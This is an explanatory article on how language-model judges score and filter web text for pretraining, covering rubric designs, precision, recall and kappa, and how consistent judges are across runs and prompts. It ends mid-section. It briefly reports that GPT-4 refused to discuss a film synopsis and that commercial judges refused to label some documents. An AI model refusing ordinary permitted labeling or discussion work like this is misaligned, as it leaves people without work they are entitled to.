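# How language models score and filter training text: rubrics, consistency and errors

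## What a language-model filter does to web text before training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from web pages. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied the public web since 2007. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* (2024), which describes how the company built an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens, reports that Common Crawl's April 2024 crawl held 2.7 billion pages. Most crawled text never reaches the model, because developers pass it through filters, which are procedures that decide which documents stay. Since 2024, the usual filter has depended on another language model, which scores a sample of the pages against written instructions.

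Raw web text is full of menus, error messages and machine-made filler. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most common long sequences in the Pile, an older open corpus, were strings of repeated characters, including a row of dashes that occurred 11 million times. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) also lists factual and grammatical errors, and reports that 3 to 14% of tokens in corpora such as Common Crawl recur in near-identical form. Training on this junk wastes computing time.

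Good text is harder to define. Wu finds no consensus definition of data quality, and Hugging Face doubts that people can always recognize it by reading a document. Developers therefore train models on differently filtered text and compare what the models can do. Hugging Face, for example, trained pairs of small models on about 28 billion tokens each, with only one filtering step differing within each pair, and compared their benchmark results. By this standard, a page is good if it helps the model, which a filter's score can only estimate.

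### Filters before rubrics

The oldest filters are hand-written rules. Google's C4 corpus dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities, and DeepMind's MassiveText dropped documents shorter than 50 words or longer than 100,000. Such rules take little compute to run on billions of pages, but they measure only surface features of a text. Albalak and colleagues note that word lists can remove legal and medical pages. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI laboratory Reflection found that DeepMind's standard rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in technical web text that it had already chosen for training.

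Statistical filters came next. *CCNet* (2019) used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. It trained small models on Wikipedia in 48 languages, scored web pages with them, and split the pages in each language into a head, a middle and a tail of equal size. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) point out in *propella-1* that fluent nonsense does well on this measure, while code and conversation do badly. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a reference-corpus classifier, which learns to tell trusted text from ordinary web text. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the positive examples were Wikipedia, books and pages from an earlier curated collection, and the negative examples were unfiltered Common Crawl. OpenAI then kept each document if a random number exceeded one minus its score, which kept nearly all high-scoring pages and a few low-scoring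 ones.

### The four steps

According to Idahl and colleagues, the current method has been dominant since 2024. Most later projects follow the example of Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb selected for educational value.

1. A judge model, which is a large language model working from a rubric, reads a sample of documents and scores each one. The rubric is the written part: it tells the judge what to look for and which score to give. Hugging Face had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 500,000 pages from 0 to 5.
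2. A student classifier, small and cheap to run, learns to reproduce the judge's scores. Hugging Face took an existing model that turns a page into a list of numbers, left it unchanged, and trained one output layer on top of it with 450,000 of the scored pages.
3. The student scores the whole corpus. For the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb this took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors.
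4. A threshold or a sampling rule turns scores into decisions. Hugging Face removed every page that scored below 3, which was 92% of the dataset, and kept 1.3 trillion tokens.

The student is used to save money. *LittleLearner* (2026), a project that trains models only on material for young schoolchildren, estimates that labeling all of FineWeb-Edu with Google's commercial model Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. FineWeb-Edu is only the 8% of FineWeb that had already passed a filter.

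Teams working in other languages have mostly changed only the judge and the sample. For Hindi, *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) used a judge to score 320,000 documents; for Portuguese, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used 700,000. Both projects scored toxicity as well as educational value. The toxicity filter is meant to remove sensitive material, so it discards high-scoring documents instead of low-scoring ones. For German, *From Data to Device* (2026) scored educational value from 0 to 5 and set its cutoff at 2, one point lower than Hugging Face's.

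That last difference shows why it helps to separate the score from the decision. Albalak and colleagues do this by treating the function that values a document and the mechanism that selects it as separate components. Hugging Face kept the same rubric, judge and student scores but set the threshold at 2 to produce a second dataset, which has 5.4 trillion tokens, four times as many as the first.

Reflection's pipeline, published in November 2026, shows where the four steps fit in a current production system. The laboratory started with 245 billion pages and had 97 billion left after deleting exact copies. The English part of these came to 111 trillion tokens. Deleting near-duplicates reduced that to 52.7 trillion, hand-written rules to 19.5 trillion, and student classifiers to 9.7 trillion. So rules still remove much of the text, and a language-model filter scores only what is left.

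The rules, however, now depend on a judge model. Reflection had one score thousands of documents in each subject area from 0 to 4, then searched for the rules that most raised the average score of the remaining text per token removed. Staff inspected the leading candidates before adopting any. A judge's preferences can therefore determine whether a page is kept before any classifier has scored it for quality.

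Reflection divided its English web text into twenty tiers of equal size by student score, kept the top nine, and repeated the better tiers more often during training, up to about twice. A page's score therefore affects whether and how often the model sees it.

### Why a rubric is not a reference corpus

Reference-corpus classifiers remained in use after rubrics arrived. The best-known recent one comes from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024). Its positive examples were popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and instructions paired with model answers. Its negative examples were random web pages. The team kept the 10% of documents that the classifier scored highest.

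A rubric describes the desired property in words, so a developer who dislikes the result can rewrite a sentence of it. With a reference corpus, the property is never stated, and the classifier learns whatever distinguishes the trusted texts from random pages. That may be accuracy, but it may equally be layout, topic or the habit of answering a question. The developer can adjust the classifier by choosing other examples. When the DCLM team replaced its positive examples with Wikipedia and kept the same cutoff, the resulting model's average score on 22 tasks fell from 41.0 to 35.7.

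In practice the two methods pick different pages. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran the FineWeb-Edu student and the DCLM classifier over the same Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one of them rated as high quality, only 10.1% were selected by both. The DCLM classifier rejected more than three quarters of the pages that the FineWeb-Edu student selected. Some of this disagreement comes from strictness, since each filter selects only about a tenth of the text and two selections that small can easily have little overlap. Even so, the overlap is too low to justify treating the two filters as versions of one instrument.

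Reflection tested both on a small set of documents that its staff had picked by hand and marked as good or bad. DCLM's classifier reached an AUC of 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu's student 0.52. AUC is the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. FineWeb-Edu's student may still score educational value well, because Reflection had chosen difficult cases, including well-written pages on taboo subjects, and its idea of quality was broader than usefulness for teaching.

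Reference-corpus classifiers and rubric filters also make errors for different reasons. A reference-corpus classifier picks up the habits of the people who wrote its trusted texts, while a rubric filter's errors come from the rubric's wording, the judge model's biases and the student model's mistakes in copying the judge. For example, Albalak and colleagues recount that a replica of GPT-3's filter preferred school newspapers from wealthier areas, but whether a rubric filter does the same would have to be measured separately. Some corpora combine the methods, which makes errors even harder to trace. Su and colleagues gave each document the highest of three scores, two from student models trained to copy rubric-based judges and one from DCLM's classifier.

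### Counting a filter's errors

A filter can wrongly remove a document or wrongly keep one. Suppose a filter should keep 200 of 1,000 documents. If it keeps 180, and 150 of those are among the 200, it has wrongly kept 30 documents and wrongly removed 50.

| | Deserves keeping | Does not deserve it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter keeps | 150 | 30 (wrongly kept) | 180 |
| Filter removes | 50 (wrongly removed) | 770 | 820 |
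| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of selected documents that are suitable, here 150 of 180, or 83%. Recall is the share of suitable documents that the filter selected, here 150 of 200, or 75%. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, and some developers prefer that tradeoff. *LittleLearner* accepts a pipeline with low recall, which kept only 35 to 42% of suitable primary-school texts in two test collections, because the pipeline let through almost nothing more advanced.

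F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. For the kept documents in the table, it is 0.79. Many projects instead report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. The removed documents have an F1 of 0.95, because a high score is easy to get when most documents deserve removal, and this raises the filter's macro F1 to 0.87. Scores also depend on the number of classes. The Portuguese student classifier in *Tucano 2 Cool* had a macro F1 of 0.57 when predicting the judge's exact score on a five-level scale, but an F1 of 0.79 when predicting only which side of a cutoff the score fell on.

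Raw agreement, the share of documents on which the filter and the correct labels coincide, is 92% in the table (150 plus 770). That sounds better than it is, because a filter that removed everything would agree 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The filter keeps 18% of documents, and 20% deserve keeping. By chance alone, it would correctly keep 0.18 × 0.20 = 3.6% of documents and correctly remove 0.82 × 0.80 = 65.6%, so chance agreement is 69.2%. Actual agreement is 92%, which makes kappa (0.92 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) = 0.74. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what a filter that removed everything would score.

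Kappa depends heavily on how rare the documents worth keeping are. If only 60 of the 1,000 deserved keeping, and the filter kept 60 but only 20 of the right ones, raw agreement would still be 92%, while kappa would fall to 0.29. Kappa becomes erratic when nearly all ratings fall into one category. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 on one such rating scale, although the ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time.

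Another drawback of plain kappa is that, on a scale from 0 to 5, it penalizes a 2 against a 3 as much as a 0 against a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point gap counts as 1 and a five-point gap as 25. It equals one minus the ratio of the average squared gap observed to the average squared gap expected if the two sets of scores were independent.

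Quadratic weighting can change kappa a lot. Hugging Face's model card for the FineWeb-Edu student compares the student's rounded scores with the judge's on 46,867 pages. The scores match exactly on 71% of the pages, which gives a plain kappa of 0.51. But 97% of the disagreements are by a single point. The average squared gap is therefore 0.31, against 1.30 expected by chance, which gives a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. If every disagreement had been by two points and the chance figure had stayed the same, the weighted kappa would have been about 0.12.

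This leniency towards near misses is reasonable for ranking documents but misleading for filtering them at a threshold, where the difference between a 2 and a 3 decides whether a page is kept. At Hugging Face's cutoff of 3, the same comparison gives an F1 of 0.68 for the kept pages. The company's published figure of 82% is close to the macro F1. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains that, even with quadratic weighting, the result still depends on how common each score is, so it can change when the rater is no better or worse.

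No fixed value of kappa counts as good enough. A common practice, which *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) follows, is to compute kappa between human experts too and check whether the judge model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The choice of test documents matters just as much. Reflection's judge reached a high kappa of 0.82 on the hand-picked set, but the laboratory had limited that set to documents whose quality was unambiguous, and most of the harm from thresholds occurs on ambiguous pages. In many comparisons, including the one on Hugging Face's model card, the "correct" label is itself a judge model's score, so a perfect result would show only that the student model reproduces the judge's scores.

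## How a rubric turns a document into scores

Depending on the rubric, the judge model may give a page one total score, assign it a set of labels, choose between it and another page, or tag every line. These output formats can lead to opposite decisions about the same page.

Suppose a hobbyist writes a 700-word blog post about fixing a dripping kitchen faucet. It opens with jokes about the noise at night, lists the tools, gives six correct steps and explains why a worn washer lets water through. Halfway down, an ad offers a washer kit at 20% off until Sunday. The post is accurate and useful, but also chatty and promotional. The verdicts below are based on the wording of each rubric, and a real judge model might decide differently.

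### Adding up points

For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face gave its judge an extract from a web page and asked how useful it would be for teaching at primary and grade school level. The judge could award five points:

1. The page has some basic information on an educational topic, even if ads surround it.
2. It touches on educational matters without fitting school standards closely. It may be superficial or badly organized, or mix in unrelated material.
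3. It suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula. It is coherent, though it may be incomplete or too complex in places.
4. It is highly useful at a level no higher than grade school, and clearly and consistently written, like a textbook chapter with exercises.
5. It is outstanding for teaching children, with detailed reasoning, an easy style and nothing complex or off-topic.

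The judge first justifies its total in up to 100 words and then states it.

Hugging Face tried several prompt formats and reports that this additive one worked best, because the judge can reason about each further point instead of fitting the page into a fixed category. It also tried pooling the scores of three judge models and found Llama 3 alone more reliable. It gives no figures for either comparison. The company focused the rubric on schoolchildren to stop the judge from favoring highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers.

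Read literally, though, the points cannot be added up, because the second one describes a superficial or disorganized page and a good textbook chapter would fail to earn it. The judge has to treat the five points as five levels, so it is again choosing a category instead of adding points. The total also mixes subject, organization, difficulty and advertising. Difficulty matters most at the top of the scale, where an excellent university lecture cannot earn the fourth point. Hugging Face relied on its cutoff of 3 to keep some advanced pages.

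Idahl and colleagues object that legal analysis and technical specifications can score low despite being full of reasoning. In *Repetition over Diversity*, a study of filtering German web text, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) looked for such cases by reading FineWeb-Edu samples at different score levels. Most low-scoring pages did have shortcomings, but a noticeable number held useful information that was not written in a teaching format.

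The faucet post would probably get 2 points. It mixes some educational content with other material, but washers are not part of a school curriculum. At a cutoff of 3, the filter would remove the post, mainly because of its subject. The ad matters little, since a page can earn the first point even if it contains ads.

### Weighting criteria in one prompt

*TBDFILTERING*, by Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues at Google (2026), uses a broader prompt called GENERAL. The judge plays the role of a curator building a library for a new mind, which needs children's stories as well as technical manuals. Linguistic quality counts for 40% of the score, knowledge value for 40%, and safety and reliability for 20%. Knowledge can be specialized or as basic as the fact that dogs bark.

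Under the prompt's rule for advertising, product descriptions that list features count as valuable, because a model can learn about objects from them, but empty sales talk does not. Pages that consist mainly of gibberish, hate speech, stuffed keywords, bare navigation links or deceptive ads automatically get a 0. The judge returns a whole number from 0 to 5, a one-sentence reason, a content type and a yes-or-no flag for whether the page is a candidate for training.

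The faucet post does well here. Instructions count as knowledge, and the ad is too small a part of the page to trigger the automatic 0. If the judge thought the post worth 4 for language, 4 for knowledge and 5 for safety, the weights would give

0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2,

or 4 after rounding. The page that FineWeb-Edu's rubric rejects is now near the top of the scale.

In practice, nobody can check that arithmetic, because the judge outputs only the total. It may apply the weights or just pick a number based on a general impression. Only a score of 0 has a description, so the judge must also infer the difference between a 2 and a 3. The weights also allow trade-offs that a developer may not want. A fluent, detailed page of misinformation could score 5, 5 and 0 on the three criteria and still total 4, since misinformation is not among the grounds for an automatic 0. A careful judge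 would probably give the page a lower score for knowledge value as well, but the prompt allows either reading. The team filtered by the score, and the prompt has no rule connecting the flag to the score. In the rare cases when the judge gave no usable answer, the team recorded a 0, the same score as for gibberish.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues had the same judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score 100,000 pieces of text from each of three corpora under both GENERAL and the FineWeb-Edu prompt. The score distributions were very different, so the team set a separate threshold for each prompt. Their method groups similar texts, has the judge score up to 100 texts from a group, and keeps the whole group if the average is clearly high or discards it if the average is clearly low. A group needed an average of 3 to stay under GENERAL, but only 1 under the FineWeb-Edu prompt. The same score can therefore mean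 different things under different rubrics. Despite the different scores and thresholds, models trained on the two selections improved by similar amounts on average.

### Labeling each property separately

Idahl and colleagues don't compute a total score, which avoids the problems of one. Their rubric for propella-1, a family of small labeling models, covers 18 properties. Eleven, such as writing quality and commercial bias, have graded scales. Five, such as content type and business sector, can take several values from a list. The other two are a yes-or-no label for personal data and a one-sentence summary.

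The rubric is about 8,000 words long and took the team roughly two weeks to develop. They started with a long list of candidate properties, merged those that overlapped, and dropped any that did not support a separate filtering decision. They then ran trial rounds of labeling to find definitions that needed work. Each value has selection criteria and examples, and some scales have numerical boundaries. For example, a page counts as "mostly content" if 70 to 89% of it is real text rather than menus and buttons.

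Educational value also has a decision tree, a fixed series of questions. A page gets the first rating that fits: high if it has explicit learning goals or a syllabus, moderate if it has step-by-step instructions with examples or exercises, basic if it has explanations meant to teach the fundamentals, minimal if it has any smaller instructional element, and none otherwise. Heavy advertising caps the rating at minimal unless the page is clearly built for instruction.

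On five of the scales, the faucet post might come out like this:

| Property | Possible values | Faucet post |
|---|---|---|
| Content quality | excellent, good, adequate, poor, unacceptable | adequate |
| Educational value | high, moderate, basic, minimal, none | moderate |
| Reasoning | analytical, explanatory, basic, minimal, none | explanatory |
| Commercial bias | none, minimal, moderate, heavy, pure marketing | moderate |
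| Time-sensitivity | evergreen, slowly changing, regularly updating, time-sensitive | evergreen |

Developers decide whether to keep the post by applying their own rules to these labels. A rule requiring at least moderate educational value would keep it, while a rule allowing only minimal commercial bias would remove it. Developers can change their rules later without running the judge again.

Even at 8,000 words, the rubric has gaps and some contradictions. In the borderline examples, a tutorial with tasks, checkpoints and solutions has high educational value, but under the decision tree it has only moderate value unless it also states its learning goals. A software reference page with examples but no guidance gets "minimal to basic", which leaves the choice between two levels open. Under a shortcut in the reasoning scale, five words such as "because" and "therefore" per 1,000 tokens are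 enough for a text to be rated "explanatory". This rule would reward a writer who pads weak arguments with such words, but not one who explains things well without them.

The models return their answers as JSON, a standard text format for structured data. When the team runs its own models, software restricts their answers to the permitted values, so a program can read every answer. This guarantees only the form of an answer, so a label can still be wrong.

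Some evidence suggests that the detail helps. When Idahl and colleagues gave several general-purpose models a summary of about 800 tokens instead of the full prompt, their labels were consistently worse, as judged against labels from Gemini 3 Pro rather than from people. The detail also takes a lot of compute to process. The full prompt is about 14,000 tokens long, while more than 95% of the documents in the corpora that Busa-Fekete and colleagues used are shorter than 2,048 tokens. The propella-1 models need only the summary because they learned the rubric in training.

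Some commercial judges refused to label problematic documents, so people labeled a small number by hand. The team has not yet trained a language model on text selected with these labels.

### Choosing between two pages

Teachers often find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to grade either one. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, applied this idea to web text by showing GPT-3.5-turbo two excerpts and asking which had the more polished and beautiful style, contained more facts and trivia, had more educational value, or required more expertise to understand. Each prompt contained one of these questions, and the model answered A or B.

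Small changes in wording shifted the judge's choices. The team found that "beautiful" led the judge to favor literary writing and "polished" led it to favor academic writing, so they used both words. Adding "trivia" to "facts" helped the judge pick out details about niche topics and fictional worlds.

The order of the excerpts also affected the judge's answer, even though the prompt told it to ignore the order. Wettig and colleagues therefore presented every pair in both orders, collected several answers for each order and averaged them. If the judge chose text B in 70% of its answers, they recorded a confidence of 0.7.

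To turn these preferences into ratings, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each text a rating *s* and assumes that

probability of preferring B to A = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A)).

If the faucet post has a rating of 0.5 and a textbook page has a rating of 1.5, the gap is 1, and the judge should choose the textbook page 73% of the time. With a gap of 2 this rises to 88%, and with equal ratings it is 50%. Fitting the model means finding the ratings that make the recorded choices most likely.

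Only the differences between ratings affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to every rating would leave the probabilities unchanged. This means no point on the scale means "good enough". A developer can use the ratings to keep the top tenth of a corpus, but not to select every page that meets a standard.

For each criterion, the judge compared 250,000 pairs taken from 500,000 documents, so a typical document took part in only one comparison. One win or loss is far too little to place a document on a scale. A student model therefore learns from all the pairs what kind of text tends to win, and this model, rather than the judge, rates each document.

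The faucet post would probably score higher on educational value than celebrity gossip and lower than a textbook. How-to writing gets no special credit, and the team's hand-picked examples of low educational value included three obscure wikiHow guides.

Wettig and colleagues tested pairwise comparison against direct scoring. They ranked ten texts by writing style, then had GPT-3.5-turbo either grade each text from 1 to 10 or compare all 45 pairs. They measured how well the model's rankings matched their own with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. Comparison reached 0.79 and grading 0.61. Ignoring ties, this means the model agreed with them on about 40 of the 45 pairs when comparing and 36 when grading. Comparison also varied less across repeated runs.

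This test was small and covered one criterion, using an old judge and the team's own taste as the standard. The judge's success on easier material is even weaker evidence. The judge agreed with the team on at least 97% of 1,600 pairs for three criteria and on 92% for facts and trivia, but the writing-style pairs compared novels and prize Wikipedia articles with spam and restaurant reviews.

### Asking a model for the criteria

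In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) thought four hand-picked criteria relied too much on intuition. From each source, they took the 2% of texts that were easiest for a language model to predict (lowest perplexity) and the 2% that were hardest (highest perplexity). They asked GPT-4 to explain why each text was easy or hard to predict, then merged and reworded its explanations into 13 criteria, including coherence, originality, professionalism and topic focus. They also added an overall score. Their judge grades a page from 1 to 5 on all 14 and assigns it to one of 15 subject areas.

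This method probably doesn't find what makes text useful, because both extremes mix good text with bad. The easy examples include a table of monthly rainfall and a passage from the Bible, and the hard ones include a garbled scan and a modern poem. GPT-4 could explain why a text was predictable, but someone still had to decide which of the properties it named were desirable.

Given the synopsis of a film about a fugitive radical, GPT-4 replied that it could not discuss politics, religion, pornography or violence. The team gives this refusal as an example of how they arrived at "proportion of sensitive topics", which later became the sensitivity criterion.

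The names of the criteria can also mislead. "Accuracy" in this rubric means precise expression and correct grammar, spelling and references within the text. None of the 14 criteria covers whether a page's claims are true, so the faucet post could still score 5 for accuracy if it told readers to leave the water on.

Peng and colleagues also argue for rating pages singly, first because it takes less computation. Rating *N* documents takes *N* judgments, while comparing each with every other takes *N*(*N* − 1), and they count 40 answers per comparison. The *N*(*N* − 1) figure overstates the difference, because Wettig and colleagues never compared every pair. They covered 500,000 documents with 250,000 comparisons per criterion. The repeated answers do add substantial computation, however.

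As a second reason, they cite a proof that reducing a model's squared error in predicting ratings also lowers an upper limit on its error in ranking documents. This shows that a student model that closely copies the judge's ratings will also rank documents much as the judge does, but it doesn't show that comparisons work worse than ratings.

The argument about forced choices is stronger. When two texts are both good, a rater comparing them must still pick one, which even people find hard. Peng and colleagues would rather accept both. They applied DataMan to the ten texts from the writing-style test, and six got an overall score of 4, including an F. Scott Fitzgerald novel and a restaurant review. That result is reasonable for a developer who wants every acceptable page but poor for one who can keep only the best tenth, because the score doesn't separate the novel from the review.

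The team tried to settle the matter by rating 58,824 documents both ways. The methods largely agreed about the best and worst texts, but documents in the middle of QuRating's rankings had DataMan scores anywhere from 3 to 5. Peng and colleagues conclude that comparison blurs real differences. Noisy DataMan scores could also produce this result, as could a difference in what the two rubrics measure. The team had no human ranking of these documents to test which explanation is right.

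### Letting labels emerge line by line

All of these designs judge a page or a long excerpt as a unit, so the faucet post and its ad are kept or removed together. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, instead had GPT-4o mini label individual lines, without giving it a list of faults to look for. The model read up to 15 consecutive lines at a time and marked each line as clean or gave it a short label for the fault, reusing an earlier label where one fitted. The team shuffled the list of earlier labels after every batch so that their order would not influence the model's choice.

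The model produced 547 different labels for 20,000 documents (328,472 lines), and 142 of those labels appeared only once. Many of the lines with rare labels were fine, so the team counted them as clean. It then checked samples for the remaining labels and removed the labels that mostly marked good lines, which left 382. A second model, OpenAI's o1-preview, sorted these into eight groups of faults, such as promotional content, navigation elements and contact details. It left out some labels and put others in two groups, so the team corrected its work by hand. In the end, 86% of lines were clean.

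This is the most natural treatment for the faucet post, since it keeps the steps and removes the ad. It might also remove some of the jokes, because the 50 most common fault labels included "informal language", "personal opinion" and even "informational content". The model also sometimes labeled phrases as mild as "shut up" as toxic.

The team discovered its labels in the data, but it still had to define quality. It had decided beforehand that good text was continuous English prose written by people, and it counted programming code as a fault. Filtering a coding tutorial this way could remove the code examples and leave the explanations.

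Two people checked the model's labels on 726 lines. Their agreement with the model across the nine categories, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.79 and 0.60. They saw the model's label before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, small models trained on the filtered text needed about a third fewer steps to match the best score of a model trained on the unfiltered text. The team did not compare these results with those from removing the same amount of text at random.

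### Design choices and the evidence for them

The six rubrics differ in more than their criteria:

| Rubric | What the judge returns | What defines the answers | Place of the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Total from 0 to 5 | A description of each point | Before the score |
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues | Score from 0 to 5, content type, flag | Three weighted criteria; only 0 has its own description | After the score |
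| Idahl and colleagues | 18 properties | Definitions and examples | No reason |
| Wettig and colleagues | A or B | The other text | No reason |
| Peng and colleagues | 14 scores from 1 to 5, subject area | The direction of each scale | Step-by-step reasoning invited |
| Henriksson and colleagues | One label per line | Labels the judge invented | No reason |

Adding criteria helps only if they measure different things. In the 14 scores from Peng and colleagues' judge, coherence and style consistency have a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly. Accuracy and style consistency reach 0.83. Creativity has a correlation of only 0.09 with topic focus, but the 14 scores together still carry much less information than 14 independent scores would. Wettig and colleagues found no strong correlations among their four criteria. This may be because they chose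 criteria that complement each other, or because they asked about each one in a separate prompt. When a judge gives 14 scores in one answer, the earlier scores may influence the later ones. Testing which explanation is right would take an experiment in which a judge scores the same criteria both together and one at a time.

Aynetdinov and colleagues chose three filters: coherence, information value and educational quality. Of 496 million German pages, 43.5 million passed for information value, 30.2 million passed for educational quality, and 24.5 million passed all three filters. About four in five educational pages were therefore also coherent and informative, but 44% of the informative pages failed at least one of the other filters. An educational score alone would not have identified many of these pages as informative.

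A score has an anchor if the rubric describes what earns it. The short-prompt test by Idahl and colleagues is the best evidence here that anchors matter, though it removed examples and decision rules along with the anchors. Encouraging a judge to use extreme scores is a weak substitute for anchors. Peng and colleagues told their judge not to hesitate to use them, but described only which direction was better on each scale. The judge gave 77% of documents an overall score of 4 or 5. Their sample may have contained mostly good text, but with so few documents scored below 4, most of the scale does little to distinguish one document from another.

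A language model writes its answer in order, so its stated reason can influence the score only if the reason comes first. In principle, this favors Hugging Face's prompt, which puts the reason before the score. Busa-Fekete and colleagues used only the score-first version of their prompt, so their results can't show whether that order made the scores worse. The order probably matters less for newer judges that reason at length before they begin the visible answer.

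Teams disagree about whether to tell the judge that it is an expert. Wettig and colleagues got better results from a plain "You are a helpful assistant" than from a description of someone skilled in every subject. Peng and colleagues found the plain version worse than an expert role that GPT-4 had written. The two teams used different judges and tasks, and neither published figures, so the choice remains a matter of custom.

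The judge often sees only part of a long document. Wettig and colleagues used excerpts of at most 512 tokens and told the judge to infer the missing context. An excerpt from the start of the faucet post might contain the jokes but none of the repair. Peng and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens, which is enough for most web pages but not for a long report.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues cut longer documents into pieces and averaged the pieces' scores. This covers nearly the whole text, but an average can hide a bad passage. For example, three pieces that score 5 and one that scores 0 average 3.75, close to the score of a page that is decent throughout. Missing the weak piece may be harmless if it is a list of links, but much less so if it is abuse.

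The propella-1 models read up to 64,000 tokens at once, so few web pages need cutting. For those that do, software adds a marker where the text stops, and Idahl and colleagues instruct the judge not to count the missing ending as a fault. Without that rule, the judge could label a complete book chapter a "fragment" only because it was long.

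## How consistent the scores are across runs, prompts, models, languages and people

A judge's score for a page may change if the developer runs the judge again, rewords the prompt, switches to another model or translates the page, even though a filter treats the score as fixed. A score that stays the same through all these changes may still differ from the one people would give. Developers of training-text filters have measured some of these effects but seldom publish results on others, so part of the evidence comes from judges that grade summaries and chatbot answers.

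### Running the judge again

A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has calculated, so the same prompt can produce a score of 2 on one run and 3 on the next. Filter developers rarely report how often this happens. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) drew three scores per page from each judge but combined them into a single score.

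*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested how consistently language models grade other models' writing when they repeat a task. Three judge models did the same tasks three times with the same prompts and settings. In one task, they decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article. In another, they chose the better of two chatbot conversations or declared a tie.

The measure of self-agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It has the same scale as kappa but can compare more than two sets of ratings. By convention, 0.8 counts as good.

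| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations | Accuracy on summaries, one run | Majority of three runs | Random sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Accuracy here is the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing would score 50%. The newest judge, Qwen3-32B, almost reached 0.8 on summaries, but on conversations it gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. Scoring a web page from 0 to 5 is a different task, and newer judges may be more consistent, so these figures only suggest that filters could be inconsistent too.

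Voting over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off random sampling, which makes the judge repeat its answer, lowers accuracy, but the drop of 0.2 to 0.7 points was no more than the usual variation between single runs and could be chance. Turning sampling off doesn't make the judge more certain. If a 2 and a 3 are almost equally likely, the judge will return the same one every time, but a trivial change to the page could still change the score to the other.

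Average scores are much steadier than individual ones. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, ran GPT-4o Mini as a judge ten times on 200 items per task. The 95% confidence intervals for its average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is narrow enough to tell strong models from weak ones. But filtering depends on each page's own score, and the average can stay steady while many pages' scores change, if the increases and decreases cancel out.

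### Changing the prompt

Wettig and colleagues found that single words, such as "beautiful" and "polished", can shift a judge's choices. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2026) tested a larger change, the language of the instructions, in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*. They had twelve judges score the same 100 Romanian texts using the FineWeb-Edu rubric in English and in Romanian. They measured error as the square root of the average squared gap between the judge's score and a reference score.

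Ten of the twelve judges did better with English instructions than with Romanian ones. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, had a root-mean-square error of 1.00 points with English instructions and 1.48 with Romanian ones. Gemma-3-12B was one of the two exceptions, and its error of 0.96 with Romanian instructions was the lowest of all. The team chose it to label over a million texts.

The language of the prompt also affected how often the judges failed to follow instructions. Switching from the English prompt to the Romanian one reduced Gemma-2-9B's failures from 71 to 16 but increased Llama-3-8B's from 8 to 34.

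Only half of the reference scores for the 100 "human-labeled" texts came from a person. One volunteer, a native Romanian speaker studying for a master's degree in AI, rated 50 texts from the Romanian web. The team translated the other 50 from FineWeb-Edu and kept the educational scores from that dataset's student classifier. For that half, a low error means only that the judge's scores are close to those of an English filter. With so few texts, Gemma-3-12B's lead of 0.01 over the next-best judge means little, though a change as large as Llama-3.3-70B's is harder to attribute to chance.

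Translating a prompt changes every word, so it is a harsher test than light rewording. It doesn't show what happens when a developer keeps the words but reorders the criteria. For language-model judges in general, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that neither adding worked examples nor asking for step-by-step reasoning made the scores more repeatable or brought them closer to human ratings.

### How people and judges rated the same pages

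A judge model can give an answer the same score every time and still be wrong, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) evaluates self-consistency separately from agreement with people. In it, two small judge models score each answer three times.

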